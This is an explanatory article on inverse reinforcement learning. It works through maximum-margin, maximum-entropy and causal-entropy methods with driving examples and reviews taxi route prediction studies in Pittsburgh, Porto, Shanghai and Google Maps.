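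For the driver who always eases back, we can require that easing back beat both alternatives by a margin of at least 1. If a is the penalty on squared offset and b is the penalty on steering effort, beating "stay" requires 1.75a − 0.5b ≥ 1, and beating "return at once" requires 0.5b − 0.25a ≥ 1. The smallest penalties that satisfy both are a = 1.33 and b = 2.67. Choosing them narrows the sevenfold range to a single ratio, although the driver has provided no further information.

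To fit the weights, the algorithm plans a path with the current reward plus a bonus for departing from the teacher's path. It then adjusts the weights to favour the features of the teacher's path over those of the plan, and repeats. Ratliff and colleagues tested this on route planning for outdoor robots, using satellite images. In a different region from the training example, the planner kept to the road after training on one path that followed a road, and stayed among trees after training on one path that did so. In a second test, with laser measurements of terrain, they also trained a classifier to copy the teacher's next step. It was right 70–85% of the time, but the complete paths it produced were poor.

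Maximum-margin planning can't meet every requirement when the demonstrations disagree. In the lane example, the drives that stay off centre require staying to score higher than easing back, while the drives that ease back require the reverse. The method therefore allows violations but chooses weights that keep the total shortfall low. If it adds up the shortfalls and only weakly discourages large weights, the drivers who split 10, 60 and 30 again yield penalties of 1.33 and 2.67, the same as if everyone had eased back. The other 40% of drives are treated as errors.

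If only 45% of drivers had eased back, with 30% staying and 25% returning at once, any reward that favoured one trajectory would increase the shortfall of the drives that took another by more than it reduced the shortfall of those that took it. The best fit would then set both weights to zero, which is the empty answer the margin was meant to exclude.

Ziebart and colleagues say the method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and significantly better than every alternative. They say this happens often, either because people drive imperfectly or because the planner's model leaves out some of what drivers respond to. Their maximum-entropy method doesn't need such a reward, because it gives every trajectory a probability.

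## How does the maximum-entropy method choose a reward?

The maximum-entropy method starts from the drivers' feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most evenly spread of the probability distributions over trajectories that match those expectations, and the reward weights follow from that choice.

### The most spread-out distribution

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If P(ζ) is the probability of trajectory ζ, the entropy is

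H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows only certain averages of a distribution should choose the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with them. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the averages don't supply.

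With the three original trajectories of the lane example, only the drivers' own distribution matches their feature expectations, so maximizing entropy doesn't change the result. Adding the trajectory that stops halfway allows more than one distribution to match. All three distributions below have an expected squared offset of 1.35 and an expected steering effort of 0.6.

| Distribution | Stay | Ease back | Return at once | Stop halfway | Entropy |
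|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers' own | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0.90 |
| One without easing back | 6.25% | 0% | 48.75% | 45% | 0.88 |
| Maximum entropy | 8.1% | 29.2% | 39.6% | 23.1% | 1.27 |

The maximum-entropy distribution differs from the drivers' own because it reproduces only what the features measure. For the model to reflect that drivers never stop halfway, an analyst has to add a feature that distinguishes stopping halfway from a mixture of the other trajectories.

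*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a second justification, in the form of a game. An adversary picks the true distribution from all those that match the averages, and the analyst incurs the logarithmic loss on each trajectory that occurs. The maximum-entropy distribution makes the analyst's worst average loss as small as possible. In the example, the loss is 1.27 whichever row of the table is true. An analyst who put all the probability on the middle row would face an infinite loss as soon as one driver eased back. Guarding against the worst case does mean accepting a higher loss than the 0.90 an analyst would incur by knowing the drivers' real split.

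### From entropy to reward weights

Finding the maximum is a standard exercise in constrained optimisation. Let f(ζ) be the list of feature totals for trajectory ζ, and f̃ the drivers' feature expectations. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number:

L = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

Here θ holds one multiplier per feature, and λ is the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

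−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(θ·f(ζ)) × exp(λ − 1). The last factor is the same for every trajectory, so it only scales the probabilities until they sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z(θ) gives the formula at the centre of the method:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

θ·f(ζ) is a weighted sum of feature totals, the same form Abbeel and Ng used for a trajectory's reward. The multipliers θ are therefore reward weights, although the derivation did not assume a reward.

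The entropy in this derivation is that of the distribution over trajectories, but some accounts blur this. The abstract of *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the method as finding the "most non-committal reward function", although the paper's equations define a distribution over trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) is more precise. Its method selects the policy with the highest entropy and recovers the reward only implicitly, through the feature-matching constraint. The distinction matters because the maximum-entropy method returns a single set of weights, with no indication of how uncertain they are. Bayesian IRL, which Gleave and Toyer contrast with it, infers a probability distribution over rewards, but researchers have made that work only in fairly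 simple settings.

### Fitting the lane-centring weights

The formula leaves the values of θ open. Ziebart and colleagues choose them by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the weights under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The average log-probability of a recorded drive is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇ℓ(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

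The gradient is the drivers' feature expectations minus the model's. If the model's cars are further off centre than the drivers' cars, following the gradient lowers the weight on squared offset. At the peak the gradient is zero, so the two sets of feature expectations match. This match was the constraint in the entropy problem, so the two approaches give the same weights.

In the lane example with its original three trajectories, both weights start at zero, so all three trajectories are equally likely. The model's average squared offset is therefore (3 + 1.25 + 1)/3 = 1.75, and its average steering effort is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. The drivers' values are 1.35 and 0.6, so the gradient is −0.4 for squared offset and +0.1 for steering effort.

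A step of that size makes the weights −0.4 and +0.1. The reward temporarily favours steering because drivers steer more than a car that picks trajectories at random. Under these weights the model stays 18% of the time, eases back 38% and returns at once 44%. Its squared offset falls to 1.45, but its steering effort rises to 0.63, which is higher than the drivers'. The next step therefore lowers both weights, and the steps continue until the model's feature expectations match the drivers'.

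With so few trajectories, algebra gives the final weights directly. Dividing the probability of one trajectory by that of another cancels Z(θ), and taking the logarithm leaves the difference between their rewards. Let a be the penalty on squared offset and b the penalty on steering effort. Then

ln(60/10) = 1.75a − 0.5b

ln(60/30) = 0.5b − 0.25a

The left-hand sides are 1.79 and 0.69. Adding the equations gives 1.5a = 2.48, so a is about 1.66 and b about 2.21.

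| Trajectory | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −4.97 | 0.0069 | 10% |
| Ease back | −3.18 | 0.0417 | 60% |
| Return at once | −3.87 | 0.0208 | 30% |

Maximum-margin planning set the penalties at 1.33 and 2.67 for the same drivers and treated 40% of the drives as errors. In the maximum-entropy method, those drives help determine the weights. For example, the 30% who return to the centre at once are evidence that steering is less unpleasant, relative to being off centre, than the maximum-margin penalties imply.

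The overall size of the weights now matters too, because larger weights describe drivers who choose more consistently. With both penalties doubled, the modeled driver would ease back 78% of the time and stay only 2%. The fit can't separate how much drivers care about the features from how reliably they act on them.

### Why the likelihood has a single peak

The second derivative of ln Z(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Variance can't be negative in any direction, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. An algorithm that keeps increasing it can't get stuck on a lower peak, whichever weights it starts from. Ziebart and colleagues state this for deterministic transitions, where each action has only one possible outcome.

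Different sets of weights can still give the same maximum likelihood. In Abbeel and Ng's highway task, for example, adding the same number to all five position weights leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The likelihood can also lack a maximum at any finite weights. If every recorded driver eases back, increasing the reward's penalties in the right ratio always makes easing back more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches. Penalizing large weights during fitting prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that this is equivalent to requiring the feature expectations to match only approximately, which makes sense because a finite set of recordings only estimates them. According to Ziebart and colleagues, the error bounds on those estimates grow only logarithmically with the number of features.

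### Adding up paths without listing them

Both Z(θ) and the gradient are sums over every possible trajectory. A car that chooses among three offsets at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all by computing the sums in two passes, similar to the repeated updates that solve Bellman's equation.

1. The backward pass starts at the end of the trip, where Z = 1. For each earlier state s it computes Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s onwards. Each action contributes exp(its immediate reward) × Z(next state), and Z(s) is the total of these contributions.
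2. The probability of each action in s is its contribution divided by Z(s).
3. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the initial state and uses the action probabilities to calculate how often the car visits each state at each step.
4. Multiplying the visits by the features of each state and adding up gives the model's feature expectations, which the gradient needs.

The algorithm then adjusts the weights and repeats both passes. For the car with three offsets, one backward pass takes 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 multiplications, instead of going through all 3.5 billion trajectories.

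Ziebart and colleagues give a small example with three routes from A to B. A driver at A can take route 3, or drive to a junction where routes 1 and 2 separate. All three routes have the same total reward, say −2, with routes 1 and 2 each collecting −1 before the junction and −1 after it. At the junction, the backward pass gives Z = e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ = 2e⁻¹. Back at A, driving to the junction contributes e⁻¹ × 2e⁻¹ = 2e⁻² and route 3 contributes e⁻². Two thirds of drivers therefore head for the junction, where they split equally, so each route gets one third of the drivers.

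### Label bias

Two earlier methods, by Ramachandran and Amir and by Neu and Szepesvári, also assign probabilities to a driver's choices, but they compare only the actions available at the current junction. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward of the best route that begins with that action. At A, the best route has a reward of −2 for both actions, so each action gets 50%. Routes 1 and 2 begin with the same action and split its probability equally, so they get 25% each and the other route gets 50%.

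This is label bias, in which paths through places with many branches get too little probability. If the three routes leave B by separate roads, the same method gives each of them a third on the return journey, although the roads and rewards haven't changed. Label bias can even make a worse route the most probable. If routes 1 and 2 were slightly better than route 3, with rewards of −1.8 each, the method would give them 27.5% each and route 3 45%. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that such a model is also harder to fit, because its likelihood can have several peaks.

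Equal thirds can be the worse answer, however, when two of the three routes are identical except for a very short stretch, as in an example from Mai, Chan and Jaillet's *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A driver would hardly regard those two as separate routes, so we would expect them to get 25% each and the third route 50%. The maximum-entropy model can't produce this split when the routes have equal rewards, because the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities depends only on their own rewards. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives, and many consider it unrealistic.

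The same problem arises in the lane example if the analyst's software stores easing back twice, as two trajectories that differ by a millimetre. With the fitted weights unchanged, the probability of easing back would rise from 60% to 75%. Mai and colleagues use a more general entropy that includes a learned function of the state, so it can account for overlap between paths. In their tests on taxi trajectories and a simulated grid, their method recovered rewards and demonstrated trajectories better than the standard model.

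### When an action has an uncertain outcome

So far every action has had one certain result. That is reasonable for a road map but not for a wet road or other people's driving. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the original formula by the probability of each transition along the path:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) × Π p(s′ | s, a)

They called this an approximation. It assumes that the randomness has little effect on how drivers behave and that Z is the same for all random outcomes.

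The formula can go badly wrong when a gamble has one very good outcome. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a safe path and a risky short cut. In a made-up driving version, a driver is behind a tractor on a blind bend. Waiting has a reward of 0. Overtaking succeeds half the time, with a reward of 2, and otherwise ends in a collision, with a reward of −100. The formula gives waiting a weight of e⁰ = 1, successful overtaking 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.7, and a collision almost nothing, so successful overtaking has a probability of 79%. No driver could achieve that, because half of all attempts fail. Overtaking also has an expected reward of −49, compared with 0 for waiting.

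The error carries over to the learned reward. Suppose 99% of recorded drivers wait, and the analyst has fixed the reward for a collision at −100. The formula can match that rate only if getting past the tractor has a reward of about −3.9. The learned reward would then misrepresent the drivers' caution as a preference for staying behind tractors.

The cause lies in what the entropy counts. The entropy of a trajectory includes the uncertainty in the driver's choices and the uncertainty in what the road does next. Maximising the total rewards the model for actions with unpredictable results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey removed this effect in 2010 by maximising only the causal entropy:

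H = E[ −Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Causal entropy is the uncertainty of each action given what the driver knows at that moment. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this part "bonus entropy" and adds that an action must not depend on states that come after it.

Gleave and Toyer work through the derivation, again with one multiplier per feature. Its result is a pair of equations known as the soft Bellman equations, with the discount factor β as before:

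Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The driver then takes action a with probability π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that V uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the maximum over actions. If one action is far better than the others, V is almost equal to the maximum Q. If there are only two actions and they are equally good, V is higher than the Q of either by ln 2, or about 0.69.

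In the tractor example, the model now averages over outcomes before taking the exponential. Overtaking has Q = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49 and waiting has Q = 0, so the model almost never overtakes.

When each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), so the 2008 and 2010 methods agree. In the three-route example, the junction has V = −1 + 0.69, and the extra 0.69 makes drivers twice as likely to head for it. Ziebart and colleagues had already published a recursion for random transitions in their paper on human behaviour modelling, but the printed equation has Z where the soft Bellman form needs ln Z.

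Economists derived the same equations more than two decades earlier by assuming that people respond to things the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that the equations follow if each action's hidden bonus or penalty comes from an extreme value distribution. The two accounts give identical choice probabilities, so recordings of drivers can't show which is correct. Engineers could still make different decisions depending on which account they accept. If the variation in drivers' choices is noise, a planner should remove it by always taking the best action, but if it reflects hidden reasons, removing it discards something the drivers were right to respond to.

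### What Snoswell and colleagues corrected

Many programs have followed the 2008 algorithm, which left open whether its formula for random transitions has a rigorous basis and whether the algorithm computes that formula correctly.

Snoswell and colleagues derived the 2008 formula without approximation. They showed that, among all distributions over trajectories that match the drivers' features, the formula gives the one closest to the distribution that the transition probabilities alone would produce, with no preference among actions. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The derivation doesn't change the formula, so it still favours overtaking the tractor.

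They proved that the algorithm's published passes can compute the wrong feature expectations, and Ziebart confirmed to them that the computation is approximate. Their proof uses an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published forward pass then assigns every state the same visit frequency, whatever the reward, although the formula makes trajectories through high-reward states more probable. A real car whose steering had no effect would also visit all states equally often, so in this case the algorithm predicts the car's behavior correctly despite departing from the formula.

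Their replacement computes the formula's feature expectations exactly and, unlike the original, accepts demonstrations of different lengths. Handling each length separately makes the computation grow with the square of the longest demonstration's length. To avoid this, they pad the shorter demonstrations to the length of the longest with a dummy state that gives no reward. This made the program about ten times faster on a small test problem and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

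They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a simulated grid of 16 cells where the agent often moves in a direction it didn't choose. They measured how much value an agent loses, under the true reward, by planning with the learned one. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for its 2010 revision.

Even the exact algorithm's loss didn't reach zero on this grid with more demonstrations. Snoswell and colleagues traced the remaining loss to the demonstrations, some of which fail because even the best possible policy reaches the goal only about 82% of the time. When they deleted the failed attempts, the loss fell to zero. This is consistent with the flaw in the tractor example. The formula treats outcomes partly as choices, so an expert's bad luck looks like a preference.

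The second comparison used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a road network of almost 300,000 segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than assuming that drivers take the shortest route, and about as badly as using random weights. The network has no random transitions that could explain this, but the trips varied greatly in length. The maximum-entropy model can still work on roads, since Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict taxi routes in Pittsburgh well, with a limited class of reasonably good paths.

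### What the model assumes about drivers

In this model, drivers choose noisily, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, or about 2.7. In the lane example, easing back has 0.69 more reward than returning at once, so it is twice as common. Drivers in the model often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make ones that lose a lot. Real drivers don't always err this way, since someone looking at a phone can make a serious mistake as easily as a minor one.

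No recording contradicts the model outright, however odd the driving, but the fit depends on which trajectories the analyst counts as possible. If the car can also stop halfway, the same drivers yield a penalty of 0.65 on squared offset and a reward of 0.28 for steering, instead of the earlier steering penalty of 2.21. The drivers now appear to prefer steering because they could have stopped halfway and never did.

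The model also assumes that all the variation comes from a single kind of driver. The split of 10, 60 and 30 could come from people who each vary from day to day, or equally from three groups who never vary, one of which always stays off centre. The fitted weights are the same in both cases, but in the second they don't describe any individual driver. A planner that picks the trajectory with the highest reward would ease back every time, even for a passenger who, when driving, always returns to the centre at once.

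Gleave and Toyer note that maximum likelihood also works with a reward that isn't a weighted sum, such as a neural network. The entropy argument for matching features doesn't apply to such rewards, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

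## What did learning from taxi routes show?

Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum-entropy method to predict which routes drivers take. Route choice suits the method because the transitions are known from a map, so only the reward is unknown.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. A program fitted the noisy positions to the road network and cut the records into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. The cuts are imperfect because a driver can drop off a passenger in less time than a long red light takes. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

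The Markov decision process has over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and over 900,000 actions, one for each possible move between segments. The destination is a state where the trip ends and costs stop, so each destination creates a slightly different decision process, but all share one set of weights. The 22 features measure a route's miles by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and count how often it goes straight, left, right, hard left or hard right.

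Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on 20% of the usable trips, or about 1,850, and tested it on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a test trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
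| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The fastest-route model learns nothing from the drivers and assumes a smaller penalty per mile on faster roads. The action-based model suffers from label bias. Its two rows use the same learned weights, the first to find the most probable route and the second to find the route with the lowest total penalty.

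The maximum-entropy model matched about 730 more trips than the fastest-route model but only about 165 more than the best rival IRL method, and both differences are statistically significant. So most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning a reward rather than from the maximum-entropy principle. The principle helped more with assigning probabilities to routes. The recorded routes were typically about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model as under the action-based one.

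This experiment tested the model on new trips in a known road network. The test trips came from the same drivers, city and weeks as the training trips, and some probably repeated the same journeys. The model's weights apply to categories of road, so it can also assign a reward to a street that no training trip used. Ziebart and colleagues expected the model to work on unfamiliar road networks too, but they didn't test it in a second city.

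### The price of a turn

Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds to make them readable. They set the penalty for interstate driving to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour, about 55 seconds a mile, and expressed the penalties for turns and other types of road on the same scale. If a left turn has a penalty of 20 seconds, for example, the modelled driver would accept up to 20 seconds of extra interstate driving to avoid it. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets. A route with 40 more segments than another gets an extra penalty of 56 seconds, equal to about a mile of interstate driving.

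A driver may avoid a turn because it is slow, dangerous or stressful. The learned cost combines these reasons, so it is not a travel time. How costs are divided between features is also partly arbitrary, as it was for the position weights in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment. Adding ten seconds a mile to every road type and subtracting the same amount from every speed class would not change the cost of any route.

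### Predicting the next turn

A companion study by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same taxi records to make more varied predictions. It begins with evidence that drivers disagree about routes. The researchers asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take on a familiar journey in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and 15 students changed their choice depending on the situation. Four commercial route planners recommended three different routes for the same journey.

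The researchers therefore added features for the time of day, the day of the week and current traffic reports. They also gave each road segment its own weight and penalized large weights to limit overfitting. This time they trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%.

The researchers compared the model with Markov models, which count what drivers did at each junction and predict the most common choice. This is the simplest form of behavioural cloning, with a table of frequencies instead of a neural network. One version used the roads the driver had just taken, and another used the destination.

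| Method | Next turn correct | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | – | – |
| Counts, given recent roads | 86.2% | – | – |
| Counts, given destination | 85.8% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | – | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Learned costs, no context | 91.0% | – | – |
| Learned costs, with context | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The counting model predicted single turns fairly well, but it predicted whole routes worse than the fastest-route model, which involved no learning. One reason is that a route contains many turns. If errors were independent, a model that gets 86.2% of turns right would get ten in a row right only 23% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that gets 93.2% right.

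The other reason is a shortage of matching examples. The counting model's accuracy fell from 85.8% when it ignored the destination to 59.3% when it divided the map into four million cells, even though knowing the destination more exactly should have helped. With cells that small, few or no recorded trips to the same cell had passed through the same junction. The model with learned costs could use the exact destination without this problem because the destination changes the planning but not the weights.

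The share of matched trips rose from 53% in the first study to 61% in this one, but the later model also had four times as much training data, so the increase doesn't show how much context helped.

### Guessing where the driver is going

The same model can infer an unknown destination from the beginning of a trip. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B. By Bayes' rule,

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

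where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths between two places, as in the method's backward pass. The fraction is large if the driver's route has brought the destination much closer.

As an invented example, suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1, and two destinations, one west and one east, each have one sensible route from A that takes ten minutes. The driver heads west for three minutes. The western destination is now seven minutes away, so its fraction is e⁻⁷/e⁻¹⁰ = e³. The eastern one is 13 minutes away, so its fraction is e⁻¹³/e⁻¹⁰ = e⁻³. If both were equally likely at the start, the western destination is now e³/e⁻³ = e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the eastern one.

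On 1,881 test trips, Ziebart and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual destinations. After a tenth of the trip, the best version of their model was off by 6.7 km on average. The best counting model was off by 9.3 km, and Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers cross a grid efficiently, was off by 7.7 km. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly better, with an error of 4.5 km compared with 4.7 km for Ziebart's model. Knowing drivers' preferences thus helped most when little of the route had been observed.

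### Cloning with a neural network

A table of counts is a weak form of cloning because it cannot apply what it learns at one junction to another, as a neural network can. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and the Pittsburgh papers do not show how much of inverse reinforcement learning's advantage would remain if a neural network replaced the table, but a study of taxis in Shanghai tested this.

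*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) used 24,470 trips on a network of 712 road links. The cloning network and the IRL method's policy network had the same structure and inputs, including the shortest distance from each link to the destination. The IRL method was adversarial, meaning it trained two networks against each other. One learned a reward that distinguished recorded turns from generated ones, and the other, the policy network, learned to generate turns that earned a high reward.

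In one test, every destination was new to the models. Cloning did much worse than IRL with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but the two performed similarly with 10,000. IRL's advantage in this test was that it needed less data.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the IRL policy also trained on journeys that no driver had recorded. The IRL program repeatedly generated trips between random places on the map during training, while the cloned policy learned only from recordings. A third method, generative adversarial imitation learning, also trained on generated trips but didn't try to recover a reward that could be used separately. It too performed poorly with 100 recorded trips and remained worse than IRL with more, so training on generated trips doesn't explain the result by itself. This extra training made IRL much slower than cloning. With 100 recorded trips, IRL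 took about 100 minutes to train and cloning took two.

### A second city with a weaker result

Snoswell and colleagues found the 2008 algorithm little better than random weights in the Porto experiment, which was similar in design to the Pittsburgh one. They started with over 1.7 million GPS records from 442 taxis and removed trips that were incomplete, shorter than two minutes, circular or more than 15 km from the city. They used 13,551 of the remaining trips for training and 5,808 for testing.

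The reward had 14 features, which covered the distance driven on roads of each type, speed limit, lane count and toll status. It had no features for turns because the researchers wanted to include the 2008 algorithm, which accepts only features of states. They measured how much of a trip's distance the predicted route matched, and how much its feature totals differed from the driver's.

| Method | Median distance matched | Median difference in features |
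|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 50.5% | 0.995 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

The exact algorithm matched more of the distance than the shortest-route rule, which needs no training. It also reduced the difference in features to 0.840 km, an improvement of about 16% over that rule.

No recorded trip was longer than 29 km, but a difference of 178 km requires a predicted route of at least 60 km, because each kilometre counts once in each of the four groups of features. The 2008 algorithm was evidently producing long detours. A likely cause is a positive weight on some kinds of road, which would make driving further more rewarding than arriving. The limited class of paths used in Pittsburgh rules out such detours whatever the weights.

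### Planning at the scale of Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues describe the largest published application of IRL to routes in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024). Their decision process has about 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million recorded trips. The main obstacle was solving the forward problem again after each change of weights. The road network's features wouldn't fit in the processors' fast memory. Dividing the map helps, but Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* explains that the pieces can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, since the algorithm must consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and its destination.

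Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward for each region in parallel. They also simplified the map by merging any segment that has only one exit with the next one, and by splitting junctions that have unusually many exits. Simplifying the map made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.

Their new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, saves time by treating drivers as noisy decision-makers only for the next few segments:

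1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard and fast way to find shortest paths, calculates the reward of the best route from every segment to the destination.
2. Starting from those values, the program makes H updates of the soft Bellman equations, which account for all paths over the next H segments.
3. From each point on the recorded trip, the program follows the resulting probabilities for H segments and then the single best route to the destination.
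4. The program compares the expected use of each segment with the driver's actual route and adjusts the reward.

The three IRL methods from the Pittsburgh study correspond to different values of H in the algorithm. H = 0 gives maximum-margin planning, H = 1 gives the action-based model, and unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy method. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch, the algorithm predicts that half the drivers take that stretch when H = 1 and two thirds when H = 2. When Barnes and colleagues tested the algorithm, H = 10 gave the best accuracy, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. They suggest that people may consider many paths nearby and only approximate the rest of the journey.

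Limiting the horizon also avoids a failure of the full method, in which the sum of exp(reward) over all paths can be infinite because a map with loops has infinitely many paths. If every junction offers three ways to continue and each segment has reward r, there are 3ⁿ paths of n segments, each contributing exp(nr). The sum is finite only if r is below −ln 3, or about −1.1. Barnes and colleagues proved the general condition for a finite sum and saw training become unstable when rewards were too close to zero.

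### How much Google's routes improved

Barnes and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. The learned reward predicted 49.6% of car trips correctly worldwide. Choosing the fastest route predicted 38.9% correctly, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised that to 42.8%. The learned reward therefore improved on hand-tuning by 6.8 percentage points, or 15.9% in relative terms. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in selected cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%. Training the global model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster.

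Results for cars in nine metropolitan areas show where the gain came from. Hand-tuning was correct for 42.7% of trips there.

| Method | Weighted-sum reward | Neural network plus a weight for every segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-based | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Replacing the weighted sum with the larger reward model improved the maximum-entropy result by almost five points. Switching from the maximum-entropy method to the new algorithm added only 0.2 points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. As in Pittsburgh, the choice between the better IRL methods mattered much less than having a learned reward, and here the size of the reward model mattered most.

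The recorded trips come from people navigating with Google Maps. Many were presumably following its directions, so a match with their routes is only partly evidence of their own preferences.

Barnes and colleagues argue against cloning but didn't train a cloned policy for comparison. They make the familiar argument that a reward is more compact than a policy, which here would need separate entries for every destination. They also argue that a reward is faster to use. Google can calculate the reward of every road segment in advance, store it and answer each request with a fast search, whereas a cloned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route. These are good reasons to prefer a reward in a navigation service, even if a cloned policy predicted routes equally well.

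The largest model has 360 million parameters, most of them weights for individual road segments. These weights can't transfer to roads where no driving was recorded. Some of them correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment.

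Barnes and colleagues also learned rewards in each of five cities in Europe and the United States and tested them in the other four. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 pairings, and the average change was a fall of about 2.5%. The largest fall was 9.1%, for a reward learned in Barcelona and tested in Syracuse, New York. Drivers' preferences therefore carry over between cities to a considerable extent, but not completely. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, which reviewed the field up to August 2026, still rates the evidence as limited both for transfer between road networks and for predicting how drivers respond to real changes, such as a new toll or a closed road.

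## How are rewards for steering and speed learned?

On a road map, a driver chooses among a few exits at each junction. Steering and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many ways to drive even the next hundred metres. The sum Z(θ) in the maximum-entropy formula becomes an integral over all of them:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ·f(ζ)) dζ

This integral cannot practically be computed exactly for a realistic car and reward. Researchers have approximated it in several ways, each of which limits what the learned reward can represent.

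One option is to divide positions and speeds into a grid and use the backward pass from route planning. Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that the computation then grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Adding the position and speed of one car ahead, at the same resolution, expands the earlier grid from 100 million states to a trillion. A coarser grid is faster, but one with cells 25 cm wide can't represent a 10 cm correction. In Levine and Koltun's tests on a simulated robot arm, the grid version of maximum-entropy IRL could handle two joints but not three.

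### Features for steering and speed

Whatever the approximation, the analyst first needs features that describe how a car moves. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, chose features for roundabouts, and Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose them for a highway. Together with the lane offset from the running example, their main features are:

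| Feature | Value at each moment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lane offset | y² | Distance y from the lane centre |
| Speed error | (v − v_limit)² | Driving faster or slower than the limit |
| Acceleration | a², or \|a\| | Discomfort, measured separately along and across the road |
| Jerk | ((aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt)² | Abrupt changes in acceleration |
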